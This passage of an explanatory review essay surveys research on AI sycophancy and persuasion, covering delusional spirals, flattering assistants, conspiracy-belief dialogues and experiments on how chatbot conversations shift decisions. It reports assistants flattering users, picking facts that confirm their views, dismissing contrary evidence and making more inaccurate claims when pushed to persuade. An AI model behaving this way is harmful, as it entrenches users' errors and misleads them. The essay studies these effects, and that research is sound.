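In another version, the user suspects flattery and uses the assistant's replies both to learn about vaccines and to estimate how often it is sycophantic. Spirals became much rarer, though they were still more common than with an impartial assistant when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. They became less frequent from 60% upwards because constant agreement is easy to detect. The user was more vulnerable to an assistant that could state only truths than to one that could invent facts. Chandra and colleagues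 suspect that selected truths make sycophancy harder for her to notice.

The large effects in the simulation therefore come from a user who reasons perfectly but wrongly believes that the assistant is impartial. Bayes' rule limits the effect on a user who suspects flattery. If she starts out 50% confident in the falsehood and correctly understands how the assistant might choose its replies, she can reach 99% confidence in at most about 1 conversation in 99, averaged over the degrees of sycophancy she thought possible. Chandra and colleagues accept that the remaining increases are sometimes small, but argue that a small rate still matters when a billion people use a product.

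It is uncertain how often real assistants reply this way. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 50% to 70% from SycEval, a study of mathematical and medical questions. But Iyer (2025) explains in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that SycEval's count includes cases in which the assistant gave way to a user who was right. Batista and Griffiths report that the models in SycEval switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases.

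The real cases resemble the simulation in one respect. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, both kept spiralling after they came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined similar conversations and found that chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages, and sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's belief. These logs can't show that the flattery caused the beliefs. They also contain much that the simulation leaves out, since its assistant only reports facts and never tells the user that she is a genius.

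### Facts and flattery in political conversations

Experiments on political attitudes help separate the effect of selected facts from the effect of praise. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. In the first, 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o, and three groups of them discussed gun control. One group had an affirming assistant, which the researchers had told to validate the participant's view, and another had a challenging assistant, which they had told to question it. The third used the standard model without such instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs.

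According to Iyer, the affirming assistant made attitudes 2.68 points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The challenging assistant made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. Standard GPT-4o did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The experiment therefore shows that an assistant told to flatter can make people's views more extreme and more certain, but it gives little reason to think that ordinary GPT-4o was making views on gun control more extreme.

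These changes are tiny compared with the jump from 60% to 98%. The conversations were brief, and most Americans have heard the arguments about gun control many times, so even a one-sided list of facts may contain little that is new to them. Someone who has only begun to wonder about her partner might change her view more.

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, which used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini with 1,183 people. The researchers split the affirming and challenging assistants into versions that supplied facts and versions that only validated or disagreed. When the assistants supplied facts, the affirming one left people with more extreme attitudes than the challenging one did. Without facts, there was no such difference. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the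 conversation.

If this result holds up, an assistant that stopped complimenting its users could still make their views more extreme by choosing facts that support those views. Watching for gushing praise would not help users notice this. Flattery may also have its own effect, since affirming assistants in the same research raised people's opinion of their own intelligence and empathy relative to the average person.

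*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), a preregistered experiment on ranked-choice voting, likewise found that one-sided information had a strong effect on attitudes and a flattering tone had a smaller but significant one. The researchers chose this policy because it is less well known. They randomly assigned participants to receive information for or against it, so the experiment tests the effect of one-sided information that was not chosen to match participants' own views.

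### Whether real users fit the model

In ordinary use, a hunch can become a conviction this way only if the assistant fits its evidence to the user's view without being instructed to. Default GPT-5.1 apparently did so in the number task, but default GPT-4o apparently didn't when people discussed gun control, possibly because gun control has two familiar sides that a model can present whatever the user thinks. Worries about a partner seem closer to the number task, because the assistant has only the user's account to work from and, in the tests of personal advice, models usually left doubtful assumptions unchallenged.

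Experiments with short, fresh conversations may also understate how much an assistant agrees with its user. Penn State describes research on personal advice and political explanations in which conversation context made four of five models more agreeable. The largest increase came when the model had a short profile of the user in its memory. Models also mirrored users' political views more when they could infer those views accurately. An assistant may therefore agree more readily with a woman who has discussed her partner with it for months than with a study participant who opens a blank chat.

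Test results also depend on whether researchers use the app or the programming interface. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the two for ChatGPT in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, and finds large differences in how the models handled delusional and conspiratorial thinking.

Users also have to take the support at face value. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw affirming assistants as unbiased and challenging ones as highly biased, which is nearly the opposite of the discounting that Bayes' rule recommends. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, 2026) likewise reports an experiment in which participants trusted reinforcing and balanced chatbots more than opposing ones. Trust is an imperfect measure of influence, though, because 59% of those who talked to an opposing chatbot changed their opinion to some extent, compared with 33% of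 those who talked to a reinforcing one. Chandra and colleagues review studies in which some users noticed the sycophancy and stopped taking a "yes man" seriously, while others recognised the flattery and didn't mind it.

A study of self-diagnosis found that people became more confident when a recommendation agreed with them, even though the agreement had nothing to do with whether they were right. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) gave 81 people short descriptions of a patient's symptoms and asked them to choose one of three diagnoses and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. Participants then heard a recommendation and answered again. The researchers had scripted the recommendation to agree with the participant's choice in half the cases and contradict it in the other half. Agreement raised average confidence from 4.46 to 5.42. Contradiction led people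 to change their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases, but average confidence hardly moved (4.42 to 4.34).

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret this lopsided change in confidence as confirmation bias, but an unbiased person could produce much the same pattern. Suppose she gives her first choice 50% and the other two 25% each, and thinks the system is three times as likely to recommend a diagnosis when that diagnosis is right as when it is wrong. Agreement raises her first choice to 75%. Contradiction raises the recommended diagnosis to 50%, making it the most likely, so she switches and reports the same confidence as before. The researchers found a similar gap among people who kept their original diagnosis, but those people probably found the contradiction least convincing. The study is good evidence that agreement raises confidence even when it carries no information, and weaker evidence that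 people give agreement too much weight compared with disagreement. Its participants also came largely from the researchers' networks and judged fictional patients rather than their own symptoms.

Finally, the support has to be new to the user, or she has to treat it as new. The assistant knows nothing about the woman's partner except what she has typed. If it repeats the slow replies and the cancelled dinner in better prose, it gives her no new evidence, and she should still be 60% sure. She would become more certain only by counting the same signs twice, or by accepting a general claim about what slow replies mean. Objections she hasn't thought of could move her further than support she already expected. This may help explain why Conlon and Schwardmann found that mostly supportive advice moved people away from their initial leanings on average.

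## How assistants change minds, rightly and wrongly

An assistant can correct a user's mistake by disagreeing only if people will give up a view when a machine argues against it. Conspiracy theories are a hard test of this because many psychologists think that people believe them to satisfy needs, such as control or certainty, and that contrary facts therefore have little effect.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had led them to it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The researchers then gave the model each participant's reasons and rating and instructed it to "very effectively persuade" them to drop the belief. The participant and the model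 exchanged three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked with the model about an unrelated topic, such as whether dogs are better than cats.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 21% among people who discussed their theory and by 1% in the control group, a difference of 16.8 points on the scale. The difference in the second experiment was 12.3 points. When the researchers contacted the first group again after ten days and after two months, the reduction had not faded. Only 27% of those who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, and most people still believed the theory, as Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* points out.

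The result fits Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, in which people can keep a welcome belief only while they can justify it. The model challenged those justifications. But the effect was only 5.8 points among people who rated their theory as extremely important to their worldview. Someone who badly wants to leave a partner, or to hire a friend's son, may be closer to that group than to the average participant.

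These figures predate a correction. *Science* published an expression of concern about the article because the analysis applied the screening rules inconsistently and a coding error left stray rows in the public dataset, according to Phelan in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues deposited in September 2026 cut the first sample from 774 people to 748, and the summary still gives a fall of about 20% that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

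### Which part of the conversation worked

The conversations combined several things that might change people's minds, including facts, patience, politeness and the novelty of arguing with a machine. *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people, compared eight versions to separate their effects. Belief still fell when participants knew that the AI was trying to change their minds, when they had to debate it, when its answers were concise, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. Only one version failed, in which the researchers told the AI to persuade people without giving any counterevidence.

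Whether people think they are talking to an AI or a human seems to matter less. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, the conversations also reduced conspiracy beliefs among participants who thought the AI was human.

Assistants may also change minds by prompting people to reflect, not only by presenting evidence. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* tested a chatbot that prompted believers to reflect on the uncertainties in their theory, and they held it with less conviction afterwards. This resembles the older finding by Perkins and colleagues that people can give reasons against their own position when asked.

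An assistant has plenty of evidence about the moon landings, but none about why a particular candidate was quiet in an interview. It could tell the manager what research has found about first impressions, which might weaken his general belief that he can judge people's drive in an interview, but it could only ask questions about this candidate.

Breaking news resembles a private decision more closely, because nobody knows much yet. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments with 1,514 Americans who held conspiracy beliefs about the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The first experiment took place within days of the event. The chatbot questioned people's reasoning and said when there was too little information to draw a conclusion, yet it could still counter the theories.

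### What an assistant does when nobody tells it to persuade

In Costello and colleagues' experiments, the researchers instructed the model to correct participants' beliefs. The results therefore show what a model can do with that instruction. It could behave quite differently by default, when an ordinary user opens an app to discuss a suspicion and hasn't asked to be talked out of it.

*Just the facts* narrows this gap a little, because an assistant that only supplied relevant facts was also persuasive. An ordinary assistant might therefore correct people without trying to, if it brings up the facts against their view. Models rarely did anything like this in Cheng and colleagues' tests of personal advice. They would probably do better on a well-known falsehood, because their training data contain the rebuttals.

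Assistants can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories when instructed to. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers had GPT-4o argue for conspiracy theories as well as against them. On average, arguing for them raised belief about as much as arguing against them lowered it. One participant who had been hesitant about "chemtrails", the idea that aircraft secretly spray chemicals, became nearly certain of it after a conversation with the standard model, which had its safeguards in place. After a second conversation, in which the model corrected what it had said, the participant believed the theory less than at the start.

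Truth had some advantage in that experiment. When GPT-4o argued against a theory, 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. This may be because some believers had never seen the strongest evidence against their theory, whereas no comparably strong evidence exists for a false theory. However, small shifts towards belief were common, and they may be enough to settle a half-made decision.

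Costello and colleagues' study also accidentally tested whether the model could argue people out of true beliefs. In 1.2% of cases, about two dozen people, the participant named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of experiments on mind control. Belief in these did not fall significantly, and the change in belief was significantly different from that for the other theories. This is encouraging, but the sample is small.

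### Persuasion by volume

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes these conversations persuasive. The researchers had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about political issues, 707 in all. In each conversation, the model argued for a preset position using one of eight randomly assigned strategies. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured persuasion as the difference between the participants' average rating and a control group's.

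The most persuasive strategy, supplying facts and evidence, moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the bare instruction "Be as persuasive as you can". Recasting the argument in moral terms and deep canvassing, a technique that human campaigners use in long, sympathetic conversations, both did worse than the bare instruction. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

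Giving the model information about the participant added only 0.4 points on average. In some versions this information included the participant's own explanation of their view, which is close to what Costello and colleagues supplied. But a model without this information can still tailor its replies to what the person types, so the small gain doesn't show that tailoring hardly matters. In the same research, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, and some of that difference may come from such replies.

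A model with web search, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, judged 81% of the assistants' claims accurate. Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. They also used a reward model to pick the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least a dozen candidates. Among open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

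The falsehoods themselves don't appear to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A likelier explanation is that a model pushed to produce many claims runs out of sound ones. A developer who rewarded persuasion could therefore make an assistant less truthful without intending to.

The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would make 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average conversation in their study had 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

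These rates look very bad next to the result from Costello and colleagues' experiments, where a professional fact-checker judged 127 of 128 claims from representative conversations to be true. The checking methods differed, and so did the tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, the model in Costello and colleagues' experiments, was mostly arguing for the truth, where good evidence is plentiful, while the political models had to defend whichever side the researchers assigned. An assistant that backs whatever the user has already decided is in the same position as the political models.

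### Assistants against expert persuaders

People who can resist a skilled human's arguments might also resist an assistant's. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy position, chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. A control group had a non-political chat.

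The human debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues as a group. They had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid preparation, and the top prize was £1,000. Most of them returned for a rematch after eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
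|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching led the debaters to write longer messages with more checkable claims, but the improvement in their results could be due to chance. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to the debaters' length and pace. It normally sent about 294 words in under a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. With these limits, it made 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

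The number of claims predicted persuasion very well across all the human and AI groups, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The slowdown changed the length and timing of the messages as well as the number of claims, so it can't show that the claims were the cause. Hackenburg and colleagues also can't say whether each claim adds a little, whether a longer list is more likely to include the argument that works on a given person, or whether people take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

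The last possibility is the most worrying for personal decisions, because it would work equally well in support of a bad choice. Participants were poor at spotting inaccurate claims, as their sense that the other party had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of claims that were inaccurate.

The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants talked either with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Afterwards they could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Giving away part of a small windfall is easier than calling off an engagement, but the result shows that the effect isn't confined to answers on a scale.

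In a follow-up a median of ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become undetectable. In the 2025 research, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The effects of the conspiracy conversations lasted better, at least over two months, possibly because people keep hearing both sides of a political issue but seldom hear anyone discuss their favourite conspiracy theory again. For a decision such as turning down a candidate, the effect may need to last only until the rejection is sent.

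As in the conspiracy experiments, the researchers told the AI what to argue for, so the results don't measure the influence of an ordinary chat about whether to move in with someone. The researchers also paid participants to talk with persuaders they didn't know, in conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes.

### Accepting answers without checking

People can also change their minds too easily. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for uncritical acceptance, which is adopting an assistant's answer as one's own without checking it. They add a "System 3", artificial cognition outside the brain, to the division of thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). Someone who surrenders lets the assistant's output override both their intuition and their deliberation.

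Their three preregistered experiments, with 1,372 participants, used an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents. The right answer is 5 cents, which takes a few seconds of arithmetic to confirm, so a person who accepts a wrong answer here has skipped an easy check.

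According to Kyle Orland's report for Ars Technica, *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. Shaw and Nave also found that a faulty AI consistently lowered accuracy, so some participants must have got puzzles wrong that they would otherwise have got right. The acceptance rate alone wouldn't show this, because plenty of people get such puzzles wrong unaided. Incentives and time pressure changed overall performance, but a faulty AI still lowered accuracy. People who trusted AI more, enjoyed thinking less or scored lower on fluid intelligence deferred to the AI more.

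*Cognitive Surrender*, a developer blog's account of the research on adipod.pages.dev, reports that deferring to the AI raised participants' confidence by 12 percentage points, even when they and the AI were both wrong. That figure is second-hand and deserves some caution, but it agrees with the self-diagnosis experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, in which people became surer of themselves after a recommendation that carried no information.

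Going along with an assistant can still be sensible. Suppose that using one raises a person's chance of a correct answer by 30 points when the assistant is right and lowers it by 20 points when the assistant is wrong. The person gains on average if the assistant is right more often than

loss when wrong ÷ (loss when wrong + gain when right) = 20 ÷ (20 + 30) = 40%

An assistant that is right nine times in ten easily clears this threshold. Users can find out roughly how often an assistant is right about arithmetic puzzles, but they seldom can for judgements about partners or candidates, so they can't tell which side of the threshold they are on.

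The 73% looks inconsistent with the older research, in which people moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate. Part of the difference is probably the measure, since people can accept or reject a puzzle answer but can't easily move a third of the way towards it. Few people are also attached to an answer about the price of a ball, whereas the believers in Costello and colleagues' experiments had reasons ready and gave up about a fifth of their belief. If attachment is what matters, users would be most open to an assistant's mistakes on the parts of a decision they haven't thought about yet. The manager might defend his view that the candidate lacked hunger but accept without thinking the assistant's remark that candidates who ask no questions rarely last.

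### Errors that start in the model

That remark would be the assistant's own error. The manager hadn't hinted that he wanted to hear it, so sycophancy can't explain it. Models pick up such biases from their training data and from the way they process text, and pass them on to users who had no prior leaning.

Abeer Alessa and colleagues had language models summarise product reviews and other texts, in research described in UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*. The summaries changed the sentiment of the reviews in 26.5% of cases, and they tended to leave out nuances from later in the text. A review that opens with praise for a headlamp but ends with its failure on a night hike could therefore be summarised as a recommendation.

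The researchers then had 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios or model-written summaries of those reviews. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. This is a difference of 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62%, though the university's announcement describes it as "32% more likely".

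The effect in ordinary use must be much smaller, because the researchers chose summaries with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive. Even if all of the 26.5% of summaries that changed the sentiment had pushed readers 32 points towards buying, and the rest had no effect, the average shift would be about 8 points. The study also measured only what participants said they would buy. The models were mostly small, and the largest commercial one was GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the 26.5% rate is a poor guide to what current assistants do. A more lasting problem is that readers can't notice what a summary has left out. None of the 18 remedies the researchers tried worked across all the models and situations.

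A bias of this kind, such as making every review sound more positive, pushes all users the same way. Sycophancy pushes them in opposite directions, which is why the average belief didn't move in Batista and Griffiths' model. But if thousands of managers use an assistant that undervalues quiet candidates, those candidates will face the same mistake at one firm after another.

Asking the assistant to challenge the user would not remove such an error either. An assistant that wrongly predicts that quiet candidates will do badly would say so to a manager who wanted to hire one, and he might mistake this for a helpful correction.

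### When a challenge does more good than harm

Almost everyone in Costello and colleagues' experiments held a false belief, so an AI told to argue against all of them was nearly always arguing for the truth. People with half-made decisions are right much more often. Suppose again that users are right in 70 of every 100 decisions. Suppose also that an assistant which challenges a decision persuades 27% of people to drop it, about the share whose belief fell below the midpoint of the scale in the first conspiracy experiment. If it challenged all 100 decisions, it would talk people out of about 8 mistakes and 19 good decisions.

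A more selective assistant would do better. The one described earlier backed 90% of the right decisions and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 decisions, 70 of them right, it would back 72. If it challenged the other 28, of which 21 were wrong and 7 right, the same rate of persuasion would lead it to correct about 6 people and mislead about 2. At this ratio of right to wrong decisions, challenging helps on balance only if the assistant is more than about 2.3 times (70 ÷ 30) as likely to challenge a wrong decision as a right one. This assumes that dropping a good decision does as much harm as keeping a bad one, and that people are as easy to argue out of a good decision as a bad one. The second assumption may be too pessimistic, given the hints that people are somewhat easier to persuade of what is true.

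A more persuasive assistant would correct more people but also mislead more. If each assistant persuaded twice as many people, the selective one would correct about 11 and mislead about 4, while the one that challenged everyone would correct about 16 and mislead 38. An assistant designed to play devil's advocate whatever the user says is closer to the second case, unless it leaves people free to discard a weak objection. Developers could improve the ratio by making assistants better at recognising which users are wrong. Training them to persuade would not improve it, and in the political experiments such training made their claims less accurate.

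## What a conversation does to choices on average

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the model what to argue for. Conlon and Schwardmann gave their assistant no position to argue for and measured whether people who talked with it moved further towards what they already wanted to do. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 American adults, who were somewhat younger and better educated than the US average. Each made 10 decisions drawn at random from a set of 30. Some had a right answer, such as the tax due on an income of $50,000. Others depended on taste or values, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger, or how to split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund.

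For each decision, participants read the task, answered two questions to check that they understood it, and stated their initial leaning, for example "send little or nothing" or "send a substantial amount". Then one of three things happened, in random order over the ten decisions:

- They made their final choice without any chat.
- They first talked with an assistant whose instructions imitated the style of a consumer product such as ChatGPT.
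- They first talked with the same assistant under one extra instruction, to help them feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.

Half of the assistants ran on GPT-4o and half on GPT-5.2. Each chat opened with a prewritten message that described the task and the participant's leaning. People could edit it, but only 14% did. The average chat lasted three minutes and contained about nine short messages.

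The two versions sounded different. When one participant leaned towards taking on many paid jobs counting the 1s in a table of numbers, the default version warned that repetitive tasks can feel longer than people expect. The more sycophantic version told another participant, who leaned towards taking on few, "Trust that instinct—you've got this."

To measure sycophancy, Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations that might come up and had Claude Sonnet 4 mark which ones the assistant raised in each chat. Human raters agreed with Claude's marks 79% of the time and with each other's 73%. In the average chat with the default version, 62% of the considerations raised supported the participant's leaning. The default version raised a typical argument for the higher option in 41% of chats with people who leaned that way and 27% of chats with people who leaned the other way, so the imbalance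 wasn't due to people leaning towards whichever option had more arguments in its favour.

### The gap between opposite leanings

In every task one direction counts as "up", such as giving more or investing more in the fund, and the other as "down". Conlon and Schwardmann converted all choices into standard deviations so that they could combine dollars, hours and percentages. The polarisation of choices is the average choice of people who leaned up minus the average choice of people who leaned down. They estimated how a chat changes this gap with a regression:

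choice = α + β₀ × LeanUp + β₁ × Chat × LeanUp + β₂ × Chat × LeanDown + ε

LeanUp is 1 for a person who leaned up and 0 otherwise, LeanDown is the reverse, and Chat is 1 for a person who talked with the assistant. α is the average choice of people who leaned down and had no chat, and β₀ is the gap between the two groups' average choices without a chat. A chat moved the average choice by β₁ among people who leaned up and by β₂ among those who leaned down, and ε is the remaining variation in people's choices. The effect of a chat on polarisation is β₁ − β₂.

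Without a chat, people who leaned up and people who leaned down were 1.03 SD apart. Chatting with the default version of the assistant moved the first group down by 0.11 SD and the second up by 0.10 SD. This narrowed the gap by 0.22 SD, or about a fifth, even though most of what the assistant raised supported the user's leaning.

The true effect may be smaller, because three of the tasks offered only two options. If nearly everyone who leans towards "cooperate" goes on to cooperate, random disturbance can only push some of them the other way, which looks like depolarisation even if they learned nothing. When the researchers used people's certainty that the "up" option was right instead of their choices in those three tasks, the gap shrank by 0.14 SD, or about a sixth, which is probably the safer figure.

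The estimated effect of a chat was to narrow the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, and the effect was at least marginally significant in ten of these. The only marginally significant effect in the other direction (p = 0.054) was in a task about buying two bags of coffee, where people who leaned towards paying a lot and people who leaned towards paying little ended up further apart after a chat. One or two such results would be expected by chance among 30 tasks, so this one probably isn't due to anything specific to coffee. In the carbon offset task, a wording mistake on the buttons gave participants contradictory descriptions of their leaning, but excluding that task makes the average effect slightly larger.

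Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts, mostly economists, psychologists and computer scientists, and asked how a chat with a sycophantic assistant would change the gap. Most, 82%, predicted that it would grow. About 10% thought that flattery would backfire by making people doubt themselves, so more flattery would narrow the gap further. Only six experts predicted the actual result, which was that the chat narrowed the gap but sycophancy reduced this effect.

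### What more flattery changed

Under the extra instruction, the share of supportive considerations rose from 62% to 77%, and the effect on choices almost disappeared. These are the effects of both versions, each compared with no chat:

| Outcome | Default version | More sycophantic version |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the choices of opposite-leaning people | −0.22 SD | −0.03 SD (not significant) |
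| Gap in their confidence about which side was right | −0.07 SD | +0.12 SD |
| Size of errors, tasks with a right answer | −0.12 SD | −0.10 SD |
| Certainty about own choice, tasks with a right answer | +0.16 SD | +0.17 SD |
| Certainty about own choice, other tasks | +0.13 SD | +0.20 SD |

Two of these estimates shrink when the analysis also adjusts for differences between participants and between tasks. The more sycophantic version then reduces errors by 0.04 SD, and the default version's effect on the gap in confidence falls to 0.05 SD. Neither figure is statistically significant.

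The row on confidence is the most troubling for anyone who brings a half-made decision to an assistant. After talking with the more sycophantic version, people chose about what they would have chosen anyway, so a study that recorded only choices would have found no effect. But the two groups disagreed more confidently about which side was right, much like the manager who rejects his candidate as planned and now has two new reasons for it.

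Within the range of sycophancy that ordinary assistants cover, each 10-point increase in the share of supportive considerations was associated with about 0.11 SD less narrowing, across the tasks and both versions. If the same linear trend holds beyond that range, an assistant would start to widen the differences between people's choices once roughly 80% of the considerations it raised were supportive. This is a rough extrapolation, and the endorsement rates that Cheng and colleagues found can't show whether assistants pass that point in personal advice, because they count verdicts rather than considerations.

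### Why a mostly supportive answer can move people back

Conlon and Schwardmann's main explanation is that people have already thought of the reasons for what they want to do. An objection is more likely to be new to them, so it sways them more than another supporting reason would.

Suppose a nurse is deciding whether to keep most of her $1,000 in savings or put it in a fund. She starts at even odds and thinks of four reasons for savings: she dislikes risk, markets can swing a lot within a year, past returns guarantee nothing, and she would worry less. If each reason doubles the odds, a strength chosen for illustration, they rise from 1 to 16, and she is 94% sure. She then asks an assistant, which lists six reasons for savings and four for the fund. She had already counted four of the six. The other two, the fund's fees and the tax on any gains, raise her odds from 16 to 64. All four reasons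 for the fund are new to her: it may well earn more, it spreads her money over many companies, she could probably live with a temporary fall, and she may tolerate risk better than she thinks. Each halves the odds, so they drop from 64 to 4, and she ends up 80% sure. The list made her less certain even though most of it favoured savings, because four of the six reasons new to her favoured the fund.

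If the assistant gave seven reasons for savings and three for the fund, three on each side would be new to her and she would stay at 94%. If it gave eight and two, she would rise to 98%. A slightly more sycophantic assistant would therefore entrench her view through the same mechanism that otherwise corrects it, which fits the difference between the two versions in the experiment.

The example depends on her recognising her own reasons when the assistant repeats them. If she took all six as new evidence, she would end up at 98% despite the four objections. Participants may have had less chance to make this mistake than ordinary users do. The prewritten message gave their leaning but none of their reasons, so the assistant had to find its own arguments. Someone who types three paragraphs about why she distrusts the stock market gives the assistant much more to repeat.

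Conlon and Schwardmann suggest two further explanations. A little validation may make people more willing to listen to an objection, as research on persuasion has found. Or people may discount an assistant's flattery, as buyers discount the optimism of an advertisement. In that case, when an assistant that usually supports its users lists four drawbacks, it is giving a fairly strong warning.

The evidence for this last idea is mixed. The default version narrowed the gap by 0.26 SD among people who used AI at least weekly and by 0.10 SD among the rest, which is consistent with regular users having learned how to interpret it. But people who named sycophancy as a drawback of AI moved no more than people who didn't, although they should have if users were deliberately discounting flattery. The experiment can't separate the three explanations, but it suggests that the arguments mattered more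 than the tone, since the share of supporting considerations predicted people's choices better than ratings of how agreeable or flattering the assistant was.

Another possible explanation is that a chat simply gives people three more minutes to think. The evidence against this is that the more sycophantic chats lasted just as long but left choices unchanged, and that tasks with longer deliberation showed no more narrowing. Extra time could still account for part of the effect if flattery cancelled it out in the more sycophantic chats. Testing a group that spent three minutes writing down reasons for and against, without an assistant, would settle the question. Such a group might do fairly well, since people can often produce counterarguments when asked.

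### Why the group without a chat matters

Conlon and Schwardmann found that talking with the default assistant narrowed the gap between people's decisions, while talking with the more sycophantic one left it about as wide as it was without a chat. People who talked with the more sycophantic assistant ended up 0.18 SD further apart than those who talked with the default one. Without the no-chat group, that difference would have suggested that sycophantic AI polarises decisions.

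Many studies of sycophancy lack a group that consults no assistant. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, according to The Decoder, participants received either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic response. Such a comparison can show which design is better, but not whether people who use the worse one would do better without any assistant, because the difference could come from harm by the first assistant, help from the second, or some of each. Whether an assistant is better than none is the main question for a user deciding whether to open the app, though it hardly matters to a developer choosing between two designs.

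The right comparison also depends on what the person would otherwise do. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had nobody else to ask. Someone who asks an assistant instead of phoning a sensible friend could end up worse off, even if asking the assistant is better than asking nobody.

### Whether closer together means better

In the seven tasks with a right answer, participants who talked with the default version made smaller errors. One of these tasks shows how the gap between people's answers can narrow as their judgement improves. A red bag holds 60% red marbles and a blue bag holds 40%. The blue bag was twice as likely to be selected, and someone has drawn a red marble from the selected bag. The odds that it is the red bag are 1/2 × 60/40 = 0.75, which is a probability of 43%. A person who considers only the marble will say 60%, and a person who considers only how the bag was selected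 will say 33%. If an assistant mentions to each of them what they neglected, both can reach 43%, and the gap closes because both answers have become more accurate.

The other 23 tasks had no such answer. Suppose that, after careful thought, a cautious person would want to put $200 of the $1,000 in the fund and a bold one would want to put in $800. An assistant that moves each of them $100 towards the middle would help both if they first leaned towards $100 and $900, but would make both worse off if they had already settled on $200 and $800. The regression doesn't distinguish errors from differences in taste, so it would show the same narrowing in both cases.

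Some chats give reason to suspect the second kind of push. The default version offered compromises, such as putting 20% in the fund, or contributing 40% to 50% of one's money to a shared pot as a "middle-ground option". Moderate suggestions like these make people's choices more similar, whether or not moderation suits them. Participants' guesses about what others would choose also became more similar, so some may have taken the assistant's reply as a hint about what is normal and followed it.

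Conlon and Schwardmann argue that learning is the likelier cause, because people improved where improvement could be measured and their choices shifted similarly elsewhere. The inference is reasonable, but it extends results from seven puzzles to decisions about generosity, risk and fairness.

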